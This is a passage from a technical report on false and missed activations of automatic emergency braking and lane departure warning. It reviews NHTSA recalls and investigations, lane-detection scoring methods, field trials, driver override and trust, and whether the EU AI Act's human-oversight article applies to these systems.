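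But NHTSA hasn't published the rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference is. Fleets that chose OnGuard might also drive different routes or report problems differently. OnGuard may brake less often in general, so to decide which system is better, investigators would need to know how both perform when a truck needs to brake.

The one-year target for the engineering analysis passed in October 2026. By early December, NHTSA did not appear to have closed it, and no recall seemed to have followed.

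### A fault found in a day and one found in five months

Engineers can usually explain a fault once they can reproduce it. In October 2021, Tesla reproduced a fault involving automatic emergency braking (AEB) within a day.

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners who were trying an early version of Full Self-Driving. Complaints about false collision warnings and braking arrived the next morning. Within hours, Tesla stopped the release and either switched off AEB and collision warnings on the affected cars or restored their older software. Its engineers reproduced the problem by evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,728 cars and 39 customer reports, with no known crashes.

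The fault was in the communication between two computer chips. One chip could be in a low-power state while the car was parked, and the connection sometimes failed when the chip left that state. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less regularly than they should have. As a result, the system calculated negative velocities for other vehicles, which made them appear to be coming towards the car.

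Suppose another car is 30 m ahead and travelling at the same speed, so there is no reason to brake. If the software wrongly calculates that the gap is closing at 20 m/s, it will calculate a time to collision of 1.5 s, short enough to trigger braking in the simplified Darmstadt system. This can happen even if the detector has correctly identified and located the vehicle.

A review of the network's training images would not have found this fault. Replaying recorded drives might have missed it too, unless the engineers also reproduced the way the chips wake up. Tesla limited the damage by releasing the software to a small group of cars first and replacing it remotely, but customers on public roads were still the first to discover the fault.

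Hyundai's investigation took much longer. It began in January 2025 after an owner complained to NHTSA, and staff first reproduced the problem in a company car in June. Over the following months they collected driving data from customers' cars, tested vehicles on a track and examined the software with the camera's supplier, Mobis. In May 2026 Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026). *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* gives a total of more than 500,000.

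Hyundai said engineers had tuned the camera software "conservatively", so it braked earlier than drivers expected when another vehicle was near. The company had 376 reports. In four of them, another vehicle had hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. Dealers will install software that better matches drivers' expectations about when to brake and how much distance to leave.

This changes what counts as necessary braking. Of the three definitions discussed earlier, Hyundai used the first, which asks whether the driver would have wanted the car to brake. That is reasonable when braking annoys drivers and exposes them to rear-end crashes, but someone also has to check that the new software still brakes in time for real hazards. Hyundai tested the retuned software on tracks in California and South Korea, but the recall report doesn't include the results.

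Hyundai's report estimates that 1% of the vehicles have the defect, whereas Tesla's estimates 100%. An estimate of 1% makes sense when only some cars have a badly made part. For software, it is unclear whether the 1% refers to cars that differ in some way or to drivers who happen to meet the situation that triggers the defect.

NHTSA influenced the outcome without opening a formal investigation. In September 2025 it asked Hyundai about complaints, and they met five times over the next seven months. Hyundai first proposed a service campaign, in which a manufacturer offers a repair without declaring a safety defect, but chose a recall after feedback from the agency. By then Hyundai had received fewer than one report per 1,000 vehicles, compared with about 37 per 1,000 in the Tesla case that NHTSA closed. Some of the Hyundai reports involved crashes, which evidently mattered more than the number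 of reports.

### Railway crossings, and braking that dealers couldn't reproduce

In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA about false braking in the 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogue. Nissan was already offering new software through a service campaign, but the group objected that the offer lasted only as long as the basic warranty and that the company presented the change as a performance update.

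According to Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), certain railway crossings and metal overpasses could make the car brake. Nissan (2019) told owners in a letter that the system used radar to detect obstacles, and large metal structures return strong radar echoes. Dealers could reprogram the radar and the driver assistance software in about an hour. In August 2019 Nissan extended the offer to all of the roughly 583,000 affected vehicles that hadn't received the update, whether or not the owner had noticed a problem. It still told dealers that this was not a safety recall.

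NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation two weeks later, partly to judge whether the campaign was adequate. NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) counts 129 complaints to the agency and 750 to Nissan, covering 843 vehicles in total. Fourteen reports alleged a crash, and five alleged soft-tissue injuries such as whiplash.

Only 36 vehicles appear on both lists, which allows a rough estimate of the total, including vehicles on neither list. The SMIRK team's method for estimating how many problems its reviewers had missed gives 129 × 750 / 36, or about 2,700 vehicles, roughly three times the 843 reported. The estimate assumes that complaining to Nissan made an owner neither more nor less likely to complain to NHTSA, which is doubtful. It also leaves out drivers who would never complain to anyone. Still, it suggests that investigators should treat 843 as a minimum.

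When NHTSA began investigating the Honda Insight and Passport in March 2024, it had 46 complaints among 250,712 vehicles, Insurance Journal reported at the time. Ten months later, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). By then it had reports about 475 vehicles in a population of about 295,000, and three reports alleged a crash.

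Honda suggested that some customers may have misunderstood the system and its limits. But many owners told NHTSA that they had taken the car to a dealer, who either couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A short test drive is unlikely to repeat the combination of road, light and traffic that caused the braking, so a failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that the owner was wrong. If the braking was normal for the system, Honda would still have to show that it was safe.

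A related investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord involves far more alleged harm. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints by the time it upgraded the case in 2024. Counting reports from all sources, it found 47 vehicles with an alleged crash and 93 with an alleged injury. Honda gave a similar answer about customers' understanding. The summary in *Forward Collision Avoidance* lists the camera, the radar and the software as components under investigation, which does little to narrow down the cause.

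General Motors recalled nearly 56,000 midsize trucks because miscalibrated software in the front camera could trigger emergency braking when there was no emergency, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). GM had received 234 complaints and reports of four accidents and three minor injuries.

### Sorting the causes

Unwanted braking can start at several points in the software, and each leaves different evidence in the car's data:

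- In a perception error, the system reports an obstacle that isn't there or mistakes a harmless object for a dangerous one. The camera image or the radar data will show the mistake.
- In a tracking error, the object is real, but the system gets its movement wrong or confuses it with another object. Its recorded speed or position will jump.
- In a sensor fusion error, the system combines camera and radar data wrongly, for example by assigning a radar echo from a bridge to a car beneath it.
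- In a communication error, data arrive late, incomplete or not at all. The timestamps will show gaps.
- With a badly chosen threshold, the measurements are right, but the rule for braking responds too early.

The table applies these categories to the public record. "Suspected" means that the cause is inferred from the reported circumstances and neither NHTSA nor the maker has confirmed a cause.

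| Case | Reported trigger | Type of cause | Neural network involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, cruise control | Shadows on fast, sunny roads | Perception suspected; loss of radar may have contributed | Likely, but not stated |
| Tesla, 2021 recall | Chip waking from a low-power state | Communication | Yes |
| Hyundai | Vehicles close ahead | Threshold | Not stated |
| Nissan Rogue | Railway crossings, metal overpasses | Perception, by radar | None mentioned |
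| Daimler | No visible obstacle | Perception suspected | Not stated |
| Honda, both cases | No visible obstacle | Not published | Not stated |
| General Motors | Not stated | Camera calibration | Not stated |

Tesla's recall shows how the categories can overlap. The false velocities would look like a tracking error in the log, but correcting only the tracking would have left the faulty connection in place. No other maker has publicly blamed tracking or sensor fusion. That may only mean that they described the problem in general terms, since "software" can cover every item on the list.

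The remedy doesn't always identify the cause. When a poor detector causes false braking, the manufacturer can reduce it by retraining the detector, or by leaving the detector unchanged and making the car wait for more evidence before it brakes. Hyundai's retuning could therefore have corrected a bad threshold in a system that perceived accurately, as the company describes it, or compensated for a camera that sometimes misjudges distance.

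Tesla is the only maker here that mentions neural networks in its explanation, and its networks ran irregularly because of a fault elsewhere. None of these files attributes false emergency braking to something a network had learned. Learned errors may still be common, because the Honda and Daimler files don't show what kind of software the vehicles use. Investigators can demand that information, but NHTSA removes confidential business information from the documents it publishes. It could still state in each closing document which type of error it found and whether a neural network produced it, without revealing how the manufacturer's software works.

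## Lane departure warning: tests, errors and unwanted alerts

The defect investigations in the previous section all concern braking. Needless lane departure warnings (LDWs) are less dangerous than needless braking because they only make a noise or shake the steering wheel, but drivers get many more of them. It is also harder to judge whether a warning was needed, since the driver may have crossed the line on purpose.

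Much of the recent evidence comes from systems that steer. Lane keeping assist turns the car back when it is about to leave its lane, and lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Both find the lines with a camera, as LDW usually does, so their detection errors are relevant here. But steering systems can also fail because they can't turn the wheels fast enough, which doesn't apply to warning systems.

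### How late a warning may come

The international standard for LDW, ISO 17361, covers cars, trucks and buses on highways and similar roads. Its current edition is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2017). UNECE's *Regulation No 130* (2014), a United Nations rule, covers only trucks and buses. EU law requires cars and vans to have an "emergency lane-keeping system", which combines a warning with a steering correction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets the tests for this system.

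In the UN and EU warning tests, a driver follows a marked lane at a steady speed and lets the vehicle drift across the line. Instruments record where the tyre is when the warning starts.

| | UN rule, warning | EU rule, warning | EU rule, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Trucks and buses | Cars and vans | Cars and vans |
| Test speed | 65 km/h | 70 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Sideways drift | 0.1–0.8 m/s | 0.1–0.5 m/s | 0.2 and 0.5 m/s |
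| Lines | One national pattern, the others on paper | Solid and dashed | Solid only |
| Limit | Warning by 0.3 m past the line's outer edge | Warning by 0.3 m past its inner edge | Car goes no more than 0.3 m past its inner edge |

ISO 17361 measures from the centre of the line and requires a warning by the time the tyre is 0.3 m past it for cars, or 1 m for trucks. If the line is 15 cm wide, a car can therefore warn as late as when its tyre is 37.5 cm past the inner edge, compared with 30 cm under the EU rule. A truck that warns 0.9 m past the centre would meet the ISO limit but fail the UN test.

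These limits are generous. Under the EU rule, the warning can come up to 0.6 s after the tyre reaches the line at a drift of 0.5 m/s, and up to 3 s after at 0.1 m/s. If the asphalt ends 10 cm beyond the line, the tyre may already be on the verge by the time the warning comes.

ISO 17361 also limits how early a warning may come. When a car drifts at up to 0.5 m/s, the system may warn no earlier than 75 cm inside the line. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm on each side, so the standard accepts a warning after a drift of just over 10 cm, which many drivers would find annoying.

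The tests leave out most of the conditions in which cameras work poorly. The lane lines must be in good condition and the weather must be clear. The EU rule requires warnings in all light that doesn't blind the sensor, but the standard track test takes place in daylight of at least 2,000 lux. The test requires only four runs, at two drift speeds in each direction. A system that warned in time in 90% of such drifts would have a 66% chance of passing all four.

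Unlike the UN and EU procedures, ISO 17361 includes a test for false alarms. The EU rule requires manufacturers to minimize warnings for intended manoeuvres and to document how the system recognizes them. The testing body then has to check that these suppression rules won't block the warning during an unintended drift, so this part of the approval depends on people reading the documents carefully.

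Euro NCAP, which rates cars for European consumers, also separates warning from steering. It defines LDW as a warning that the car is about to drift beyond a marked edge line. Its definition of emergency lane keeping, which steers the car and is on by default, also covers road edges and drifts towards oncoming or overtaking traffic.

Steering systems can perform very differently in repeated track runs. Svenson reports on a medium-duty truck with lane keeping assist, tested at 72 km/h. When it drifted right at 0.2 m/s, it went 44 cm out of its lane in one run and 1 cm in the next. It went more than 30 cm out in 12 of 20 runs at drift speeds of up to 0.6 m/s.

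### Scoring lane detectors in pixels

Before any track test, developers score the network that finds the lane lines against annotated images. One common scoring method comes from a 2017 competition run by the company TuSimple. A detected point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the annotator's line, and a line counts as found if more than 85% of its points are correct.

Another method treats each line as a strip 30 pixels wide and measures the overlap (IoU) between the detected strip and the annotated one. *LanePerf* (2025) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold. Engineers then combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

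F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two parallel strips are offset by *s* pixels, measured across the strips, their IoU is (30 − *s*) / (30 + *s*). A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows an error of up to 10 pixels. *GFSR* (2026), which describes a newer lane detector, also reports results at a threshold of 0.75, which allows about 4 pixels.

A pixel covers more road at greater distances. Where a 3.5 m lane is 700 pixels wide in the image, an error of 20 pixels is 10 cm. Farther ahead, where the lane is 100 pixels wide, the same error is 70 cm. The TuSimple score treats both errors alike, although lane departure warning depends mostly on the line beside the car. *PolyLaneNet* (2020) used the score but criticized it as "too permissive".

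### From pixels to position in the lane

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, tested how well these scores predict driving. They also objected that the usual scores give the lines of neighbouring lanes as much weight as the two lines of the car's own lane. A car can follow the wrong line if the model misses the nearest one, whereas missing the far line of the next lane hardly matters.

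Researchers simulated lane centring, which steers the car, using four neural-network lane detectors and the control software from OpenPilot, an open-source driving system. For each of 100 one-second scenes from real drives, the detector found the lines, the controller set a steering angle, and software altered the next camera image to match the car's new position. They recorded the car's largest distance from the lane centre over 20 frames. They then repeated the test with a pattern, 3.6 m wide and 36 m long, added to the road in the images and designed to mislead each detector.

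| Detector | Accuracy, normal road | Distance from centre | Accuracy, altered road | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

On normal roads, SCNN's accuracy was 15 percentage points higher than PolyLaneNet's, but it kept the car no closer to the centre. On altered roads, PolyLaneNet kept the car in position best, although it ranked third in accuracy. After the researchers trained all four detectors on more scenes like those in the test, each had an accuracy of 92% or 93% on normal roads, but the car's distance from the centre still ranged from 0.13 m to 0.20 m.

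Sato and Chen's interpretation of their correlations is less convincing. For each detector, they compared accuracy with the car's distance from the centre across the 100 normal scenes and found correlations between −0.57 and −0.65. They take this as a sign that better scores may go with worse driving, but a negative correlation means that the car tended to stay closer to the centre in scenes where accuracy was higher. The usual score therefore seems fairly useful for finding a detector's difficult scenes, though poor for choosing between detectors. On altered roads the correlations were between −0.27 and 0.08, so accuracy predicted very little about the car's distance from the centre.

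Because the full simulation takes a lot of computing, the researchers also devised a shortcut that needs only one image. The car steers once using the detector's output, then follows the true lane centre for several more steps, while the software records its largest deviation. This measure's correlation with the full simulation was at least 0.93 for every detector on altered roads, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.93 on normal roads. Measuring the detector's error in metres without simulating the steering worked less well, because errors far ahead of the car dominated the result.

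For LDW, the most useful measure would be how early or late the warning comes. If the software places the line 20 cm too far from the wheel, the warning comes 0.4 s late when the car drifts at 0.5 m/s, and 2 s late at 0.1 m/s. Sato and Chen's metrics don't measure this, but a developer could calculate it from the same labels.

### Newer measures

Later work has mostly tried to include the consequences of an error. *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety score for lane detection, and *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a score for detecting road users. If the detected lane is far enough off, the scoring software checks whether the error extends into an oncoming lane and how fast a collision there would be. The combined score also falls if the detector has missed a road user inside the wrongly detected lane.

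This makes sense for a car that steers by the detected lane. For LDW, it could help reviewers decide which missed warnings to examine first, since drifting into oncoming traffic is usually worse than drifting onto a wide hard shoulder. But the 2025 version averages sideways errors near the car with those far ahead, so it could have the same problem with distant errors that Sato and Chen found.

A score for a whole dataset doesn't show whether the detector failed in a particular image. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore calculates an error for each image from lanes within 25 m of the car and counts an error of more than 0.5 m as a failure. That limit is loose for LDW. The calculation also averages only lanes that the software could match with a label, so a lane that the detector missed completely doesn't raise the average.

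A good score on one set of roads may not hold on another. *LanePerf* describes a way to estimate the F1 score on roads that nobody has labelled. A developer could use this to detect a drop in performance in a new country, but someone would still have to look at the images to find the cause. The estimate also has the same weaknesses as F1.

### Where lane detection fails

The largest open collection of lane failures, *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, University of South Florida, 2025), covers lane keeping, not LDW. It contains 389 hours of driving data from 62 car models. Most of the data comes from rental cars in and around Tampa, on routes chosen to include difficult stretches. Visibility problems accounted for more than 60% of the times lane keeping switched itself off.

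*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this dataset to compare failures with a random sample of normal driving. On clear, fairly straight roads with visible lines, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre. Failures were most strongly associated with worn lines, little contrast between line and road, and sharp bends. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left as a truck passed, and the driver had to take over.

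Snow can hide lane lines, and so can the spray that other vehicles throw up in rain. Low sun can overexpose the lines in the camera image. Where lanes merge, a line may end, and some cars then followed a different one. Lane departure warning could fail in the same ways. The driver gets no warning if the camera finds no line, and may get a false warning or none if it follows the wrong line.

One Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 m towards the outside of a sharp bend, and the researchers suspect that limits on its steering kept it from turning quickly enough. An LDW system in the same car might have detected the line easily, so the overall share of failures in sharp bends can't be applied to warnings.

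The Florida figures also depend on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which labelled the weather, light and state of the lines. When the team checked 2,000 images by hand, it was right in more than 94% of cases overall. It tended to describe conditions as worse than people did, which may exaggerate the share of failures on worn lines. The studies report shares rather than failures per kilometre, so they don't show how often a driver should expect a failure.

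There is less evidence on road works. The Florida team included construction zones but didn't report a separate failure rate for them, and ISO 17361 excludes temporary and irregular markings. The standard therefore leaves out some of the hardest scenes, such as a temporary yellow line painted beside an old white one.

Warnings at tar seams are hard to review because ISO 17361 lets a system use seams, kerbs or ruts to locate the lane when there are no painted lines. Such a warning can therefore be reasonable on an unmarked road but false on a marked one. Reflective tar caused some of the few false warnings in the Virginia Tech truck study.

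The EU rule doesn't require the system to work on roads without edge lines. If there is a line on only one side, the 2007 edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* allows the software to place an imaginary line on the other side, based on an assumed lane width. If the assumed width is 3.5 m but the lane is only 3 m wide, the imaginary line is half a metre beyond the real edge, and at a drift of 0.5 m/s the warning comes one second late.

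### False alerts and unwanted alerts

A false alert occurs when the car isn't crossing or about to cross a valid line, for example because the camera has mistaken a tar seam for one. An unwanted alert occurs when the driver is crossing a line on purpose. Both count as false activations in the sense used so far, because the driver needed neither, but they need different remedies.

Better detection can reduce false alerts but not unwanted ones, because in those cases the system has already found the line correctly. Engineers rely on the suppression rules described earlier to reduce unwanted alerts, but these rules can also silence a needed warning, for instance when a driver who has been looking at a phone brakes late while drifting.

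Unwanted warnings far outnumbered false ones in the Virginia Tech study, so a developer who reported only the false ones would make the system seem much less annoying than it was.

The European Commission requires the system to warn drivers at both solid and dashed lines but requires steering only at solid ones. Drivers may legally cross dashed lines, and the Commission considered it too hard to recognize whether they intend to. This is a sensible compromise because an unwanted beep is easier to ignore than an unwanted pull on the steering wheel.

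### Field trials, old and new

In one of the earlier US trials, known as IVBSS, 18 professional drivers used 10 trucks fitted with a prototype that warned of forward collisions, lateral drift and unsafe lane changes. After 10 months, 15 of them preferred a truck with the system, according to the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute's *Integrated vehicle-based safety systems heavy-truck field operational test key findings report*. Researchers found no harmful changes in their driving.

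That is encouraging, but the drivers were judging three kinds of warning together. A driver might like the forward collision warning enough to put up with a bad drift warning. Their preference also doesn't measure what share of the drift warnings was false or unwanted.

The truck study that Svenson presented in 2025 recorded 40,869 lateral activations in 1.89 million miles. That is about one every 74 km, or 1.3 an hour. The two systems in the older Virginia Tech study gave more lane warnings, at 2.4 and 14.5 an hour.

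The drop in activations doesn't establish an improvement. The new figures don't separate needed alerts from false or unwanted ones, and "lateral activations" may include more than lane warnings. The trucks, routes and drivers also differed. Activations could have fallen because detection improved or drivers used the turn signal more, but also because the system missed more drifts or drivers had switched it off.

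### What a reviewer needs to see

To judge an alert, a reviewer has to determine whether the line was valid, whether the wheel was about to cross it, and whether the driver meant to cross. Road video usually shows whether the line was valid. A camera pointing down at the front wheel would show the crossing much better than the view through the windscreen.

To judge whether the driver meant to leave the lane, the reviewer also needs the turn signal, the steering and pedal movements, and video of the driver's face that shows where the driver was looking. The recording has to start well before the alert. The equipment in the trucks covered by the US Department of Transportation's *Empirical ADAS Truck Crash Analyses Using Onboard Safety Monitoring Systems* (2024) records several camera views and uploads 20-second clips when a driver assistance system activates or the truck swerves.

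The turn signal is of limited use to a reviewer judging whether a driver meant to change lanes. Signaling usually suppresses the warning, so nearly every alert in the log involves a driver who didn't signal, including many who meant to change lanes. To find out whether the signal suppressed a needed warning, the reviewer would have to look at lane crossings that produced no alert.

A driver's intention is harder to label than a collision course. The Darmstadt rule for AEB could compare a predicted collision with where the road users actually went, but a car's path doesn't show what the driver intended. A driver giving a cyclist more room and a driver reading a message can both cross a line by 40 cm.

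The driver's gaze would distinguish some accidental drifts from intended lane changes, but not all. Someone looking straight ahead may be half asleep, and someone looking away may be checking a mirror before changing lanes. The driver's response to the alert is ambiguous too. A driver who steers back may have noticed an accidental drift, or may have meant to change lanes and been startled by the noise.

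Reviewers therefore need a way to record that they can't tell. Suppose they watch 1,000 alerts and find 20 false, 550 intended crossings, 250 accidental ones and 180 unclear. The share of alerts that the driver needed is then somewhere between 25% and 43%. If the reviewers had to choose in every case, they would report a single percentage that looked more certain than it was.

To find missed warnings, a team has to search for lane crossings instead of starting from alerts. *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data* describes software that searched more than 36 million miles of everyday driving for these crossings and separated departures from lane changes. The software was meant to help develop steering systems, but an LDW team could use the same approach to find accidental departures that produced no warning and have people review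 them.

### The effect on crashes

The clearest estimate for LDW itself dates from 2018. Cicchino's *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* found that, after adjusting for driver demographics, US cars with LDW had 11% fewer crashes of the types it is meant to prevent, and 21% fewer of those with injuries. The injury result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is less certain.

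These figures describe cars that have LDW, whether or not the driver has it switched on. If half of the drivers had turned it off, an average reduction of 11% would mean a 22% reduction among those who left it on. Some warnings also fail to prevent a crash because the driver is asleep or hears the alert too late to steer back.

More recent US research uses much larger datasets. According to MITRE (2025), which manages the PARTS data, the partnership's January 2025 study linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It examined LDW, lane keeping and lane centring as well as AEB. For a further analysis in November 2025, which focused on injuries, MITRE reports a significant reduction in relevant injury crashes for lane keeping assist. Because lane keeping assist steers the car, this result can't replace the 2018 estimate for warnings.

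The effect of warnings alone may become harder to measure. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that 86.3% of 2023 US models have lane keeping assist, which leaves few new cars that can only warn the driver.

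## What the driver can correct while the car is moving

Lane departure warning (LDW) leaves the decision to the driver, who can steer back, carry on or ignore the alert. A false alert that the driver ignores causes only some annoyance. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes before the driver decides, and the driver can at most override it once the car has begun to slow. When either function misses a danger, the car gives no warning, and the driver has to notice the danger unaided.

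### Overriding the brakes

EU law requires automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems to let the driver override them, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex. Under UN Regulation 152, the driver can override emergency braking with any action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the turn signal.

A pedal sensor measures the pedal's position but not the driver's intention. Its readings may look the same when a driver presses the accelerator hard to override mistaken braking on a clear road and when a driver who wants to stop panics and hits the wrong pedal.

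Software can only look for patterns that suggest an override is deliberate. If the driver was already pressing the accelerator when braking began, the press is weak evidence of a decision, so the system can wait for the driver to press further. It can also require the pedal to pass a high threshold or stay above it for a moment. A sharp turn of the wheel is ambiguous too, because it can be a planned swerve or a startled reaction.

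Each extra condition for cancelling automatic braking makes a panicking driver less likely to cancel it when the car needs it, but also prolongs false braking that the driver is right to cancel. Manufacturers rarely publish their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how a particular car is set.

How a system responds to an override may also influence what drivers do later. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers whose systems allow some manual steering were more willing to steer in difficult situations than drivers used to systems that switch off when they try to share the steering. The study concerned partial automation, which steers continuously, so it is only weak evidence about emergency functions.

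### How much time a person needs

Drivers typically need about 0.7 s to start braking when they expect to, and about 1.5 s when something surprises them. In the earlier example, AEB began to brake 1.6 s before impact, so a driver who first noticed the obstacle at that moment would have almost no time left to help.

False braking nearly always surprises the driver. In the 1.5 s before the driver begins to override it, a car decelerating at 9 m/s² loses 49 km/h, and one decelerating at 4 m/s² loses 22 km/h. In the Virginia Tech truck study, false braking lasted about 0.3 s on average, which is too short for anyone to override. An override can therefore shorten only the longer activations, but those are also the most likely to cause a crash.

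The driver behind has to react as well. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes falsely at 9 m/s², and the following driver brakes equally hard 1.5 s later. If the first car brakes to a stop, the gap shrinks by 42 m. If its driver overrides the braking after 1.5 s, the gap shrinks by only 20 m. A car following one second behind, at a distance of 28 m, would crash in the first case but not in the second. A car following 15 m behind would crash in both cases.

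Reaction time matters for LDW too. Under the EU test, the warning may come when the tyre is already 30 cm past the line's inner edge. At a drift of 0.5 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 s to respond lets the car drift another 75 cm. If the line is 15 cm wide, the tyre ends up 90 cm beyond it, where the car could hit an oncoming car in the middle of its lane, which may be only 85 cm from the line. A driver who responds in 0.7 s gets no more than about 50 cm beyond the line.

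In *Evaluation of Heavy-Vehicle Collision Warning Interfaces*, Tidwell, Soccolich and Hanowski (2026) tested forward collision warnings for trucks at night. Drivers who received the warnings responded significantly faster than drivers who didn't. When the researchers delayed the visual part of the alert, every driver looked at the road first, but they didn't brake sooner.

### Controllability

ISO 26262 accounts for such reactions through controllability, a judgment of how likely the people involved are to be able to avoid harm after a malfunction. The standard's guidance puts an event in class C1 if at least 99% of people can usually avoid harm, in C2 if at least 90% can, and in C3 if fewer can. Because a lower class can mean a lower ASIL, engineers who expect more drivers to be able to avoid harm may develop the system to less strict requirements.

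Engineers often have to rely on judgement because the percentages are hard to test. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 drivers would have to be tested without a failure to show with 95% confidence that 99% can cope, and about 30 to show that 90% can. Volunteers on a test track also tend to expect something to happen, so they react faster than drivers on an ordinary journey.

False braking also involves the driver behind, who can't override it and whose only warning may be the car's brake lights. That driver may be in a loaded truck, which can't brake as hard as a car. Rating false braking as "controllable" therefore partly assumes that following drivers leave enough distance.

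### What unwanted alerts do to trust

Drivers can also switch off a poor system. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reviews earlier research in which annoyance was a main reason for doing so. Drivers found audible lane warnings more annoying than collision warnings, probably because lane warnings come much more often and many people change lanes without signalling. In one simulator study, drivers found lane departure warning more pleasant to use when it gave fewer false warnings. In another, they trusted early warnings more than late ones.

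Those studies measured acceptance and trust. Drivers may also respond more slowly to an alert that is usually unnecessary, since they might check the road first, but a driver's dislike of a system doesn't show how many tenths of a second the driver loses.

Cox and colleagues had observers check the settings of 2,384 vehicles that customers brought to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. The vehicles came from six manufacturers and had systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

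| System | Vehicles checked | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | 293 | 93% |
| LDW without steering | 22 | 59% |
| LDW with steering correction | 2,362 | 87% |

Of the vehicles in the last row, 76% had the steering correction on and 11% had only the warning on. The figure for lane departure warning without steering correction comes from 13 of 22 vehicles, so its 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 77%. Warning-only systems had become too rare for a more precise estimate.

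In a similar study from 2016, lane systems were on in only 51% of vehicles. The rise to 87% partly reflects a different mix of cars, because Mazda and Volvo, whose drivers rarely switch these systems off, each made up about a third of the newer sample. But use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo vehicles with steering correction.

Design seems to affect whether drivers leave lane systems on. Most of the manufacturers now use a vibrating steering wheel instead of a sound, and the brands that still relied on sound had the highest share of systems switched off. After allowing for manufacturer, age and mileage, Cox and colleagues found that lane systems were 15% more likely to be on if switching them off required going through a settings menu rather than pressing a button once. The likelihood fell by 2% with every additional 10,000 miles on the odometer, perhaps because some drivers gradually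 lose patience.

The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* reports that nearly 45% of drivers surveyed said they had turned off lane-keeping assist. This is compatible with the dealership result, though it looks much worse. A driver who once switched the system off for roadworks counts toward the 45%, but an observer at a dealership would probably find the system on. Neither figure measures how many drivers leave the alerts on and ignore them.

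### When the systems may be off

In the EU, drivers can switch off AEB and lane-keeping systems only one at a time and only through a sequence of actions. Both must come back on whenever the driver starts the vehicle. The same rules apply to AEB and LDW in trucks and buses. The driver must also be able to silence audible warnings easily, without disabling anything else. Silencing a system that only warns nearly switches it off, since only a light or a vibration remains.

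The American results support making drivers go through several steps, but they provide less evidence about the automatic restart, because Cox and colleagues chose to study systems without one. They note that most manufacturers in their sample have either removed the option to switch off AEB or made the system come back on at every start. One exception is the Ford F-150 pickup, whose owners may fit a snowplough in front of the sensors. Front crash prevention was off in 14% of those trucks.

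### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article doesn't require a person to approve every decision.

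AEB would meet part of this description, because the driver can override it and switch it off. But drivers can't see which objects the detector has found. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can't tell until it fails to brake.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AEB or LDW in vehicles approved under EU vehicle law. A neural network used for AEB probably counts as high-risk, because it is meant to prevent injuries and so fits the Act's definition of a safety component. But both of the main vehicle approval regulations are in Section B of Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*), and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists those articles and doesn't include Article 14. The original 2024 Act had a similar exclusion, so the amendment didn't remove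 an existing protection for drivers.

The requirements could still come through vehicle law. A recital to the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, says the laws for such products are expected to adopt matching requirements "in due course", but recitals aren't binding and this one sets no date. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces a firmer provision, under which the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain acts under the general vehicle approval regulation. The European Commission's *Article 109* adds the same duty to the vehicle safety regulation, but only to its article on automated vehicles, not the one that covers AEB and lane-keeping.

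### An AI checklist applied to AEB

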